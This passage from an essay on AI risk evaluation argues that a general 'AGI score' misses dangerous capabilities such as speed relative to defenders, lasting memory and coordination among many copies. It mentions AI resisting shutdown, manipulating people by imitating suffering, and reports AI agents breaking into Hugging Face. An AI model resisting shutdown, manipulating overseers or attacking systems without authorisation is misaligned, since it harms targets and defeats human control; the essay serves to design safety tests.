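Vision could still become important for biological weapons, although in 2025 the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. Novices in the laboratory trial seem to have lacked practical skill, and a model that could watch them work and correct their mistakes might remove that obstacle. A checklist should therefore include how well a model can coach someone through laboratory work by video, but a general vision score would add little.

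The theory behind the AGI score also covers physical and sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains. Leaving them out would suit a danger checklist for hacking, persuasion or AI research, which an AI can do without a body.

Other routes do need physical work. Gubrud's self-running war machine would need robots, and somebody has to handle the materials for a virus. But an AI could get this work done by instructing people or controlling laboratory equipment. A checklist should therefore record what equipment and helpers a system has access to.

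### Speed and creativity

GPT-5 scored only three out of ten for speed. According to Khoja and Hiscott, it is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks that involve images, sound or operating a computer. The AGI score doesn't measure how far a system exceeds human speed, which is the most important part of this profile. A system that reads a thousand times as fast as a person earns the same single point for reading as one that only matches a person.

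An AI's ability to work at human speed adds little danger by itself, because an attacker could hire a human. Suppose a company's defenders need six hours to notice an intruder and shut them out (again, the figures are invented). An attack that takes a skilled person 20 hours would fail, but an AI working five times as fast would finish in four. A danger checklist should therefore compare an AI's speed with the defenders' response time, not with the speed of an educated adult.

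Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties partly because judging the quality of a new idea is so subjective. Quality is much easier to judge in hacking, because evaluators can check whether a new exploit works. OpenAI already requires new exploits or new attack strategies for its Critical level. Testing for these is a more useful way to assess dangerous creativity than asking a model to list uses for a pencil.

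### Emotion and consciousness

Researchers have not shown that an AI needs feelings or consciousness to do harm. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety organisation, argues that consciousness does not affect whether a system can take dangerous actions.

Testers can look for unauthorised attacks and resistance to shutdown directly, and they would need to do so whatever an AI felt. The best argument for including emotion on the checklist is that feelings drive people to do harm. An AI that feared shutdown might resist it, for example, but an AI without fear might also resist if staying on helped it finish a task.

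Recognising and imitating emotion are separate skills that could help an AI manipulate people. People who believe an AI is suffering may hesitate to switch it off, whether or not they are right. Tests of manipulation should cover this.

Emotion and consciousness matter more for moral status than for danger. Moral status concerns whether a system's interests count for their own sake. If an AI could suffer, people might have duties to it when they train it, test it or switch it off. Whether an AI can suffer deserves serious research, but a company could not use the answer to determine whether a model could attack a power grid.

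### Missing faculties as a last warning

The strongest argument for listing distinctively human abilities is that AI can't yet do the most dangerous work alone because it lacks some of them. If so, a sudden improvement in one of the missing abilities would be a valuable warning.

Khoja and Hiscott distinguish ordinary engineering from breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and from still larger changes in how researchers build AI. They single out continual learning as the ability to watch because they think it needs a breakthrough, while ordinary engineering can probably fix GPT-5's other weaknesses. In 2025 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

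This argument is convincing for work that requires fully replacing a person, such as running a factory for years, but it does not justify using the total score as an alarm. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of full marks, and only ten of those points were for storing memories. Ordinary engineering could raise a system to 90% without the ability that Khoja and Hiscott consider hardest. Anyone who wanted warning of that ability would have to watch the memory score separately.

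The scores also came too late to be much use in real incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the newest score Hendrycks and colleagues had published was for GPT-5. The agents may have had much better memories than GPT-5, but nobody had published a score that would have shown it.

Researchers could test the argument by having the same model attempt a week-long simulated attack twice, once with ordinary notes and once with lasting memory. If it succeeded only with lasting memory, memory would be a bottleneck for that kind of attack and belong on the checklist. If it succeeded both times, the lack of human-like memory would offer no protection against such an attack.

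### Dangerous abilities that people lack

A list of human abilities leaves out whatever people can't do. Burnell and colleagues mention two examples, sensing distance with lasers and generating images directly, and expect AI to develop more. Neither is especially alarming. Running many copies of a system, coordination among those copies and superhuman breadth are much more dangerous, and none of them counts toward the AGI score.

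Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They distinguish AGI from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and from "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without people. Either could arrive before or after AGI.

A human expert may need years to train a successor, but a company can quickly start another copy of a model. Copies can also divide up a search. If a network has 700 possible ways in and an agent needs an hour to check each one, a single agent could take 29 days, while 700 copies that share their results would need an hour. A test of human abilities would not measure this difference, because each copy would get the same score as the single agent.

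OpenAI's agents achieved more together in the attack on Hugging Face than any of them could have alone. But copies of one model miss the same things, so 700 of them are less useful than 700 different experts. Testers should therefore measure what a group can do, using as many copies as a real operator could afford.

The AGI score also takes one educated person as its standard. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined knowledge and skills of many people, although that combination could be very useful to a criminal. Suppose a plot needs four specialists, and each one the criminal approaches has a 20% chance of going to the police. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is

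0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

An AI that could replace all four would remove that risk for the criminal, even if it was no better than each specialist in their own field. CeSIA similarly warns that some combinations of abilities could be dangerous before a system reaches human level on most tasks. Testers who examine one subject at a time could miss this danger, so they also need tasks that require several specialities at once.
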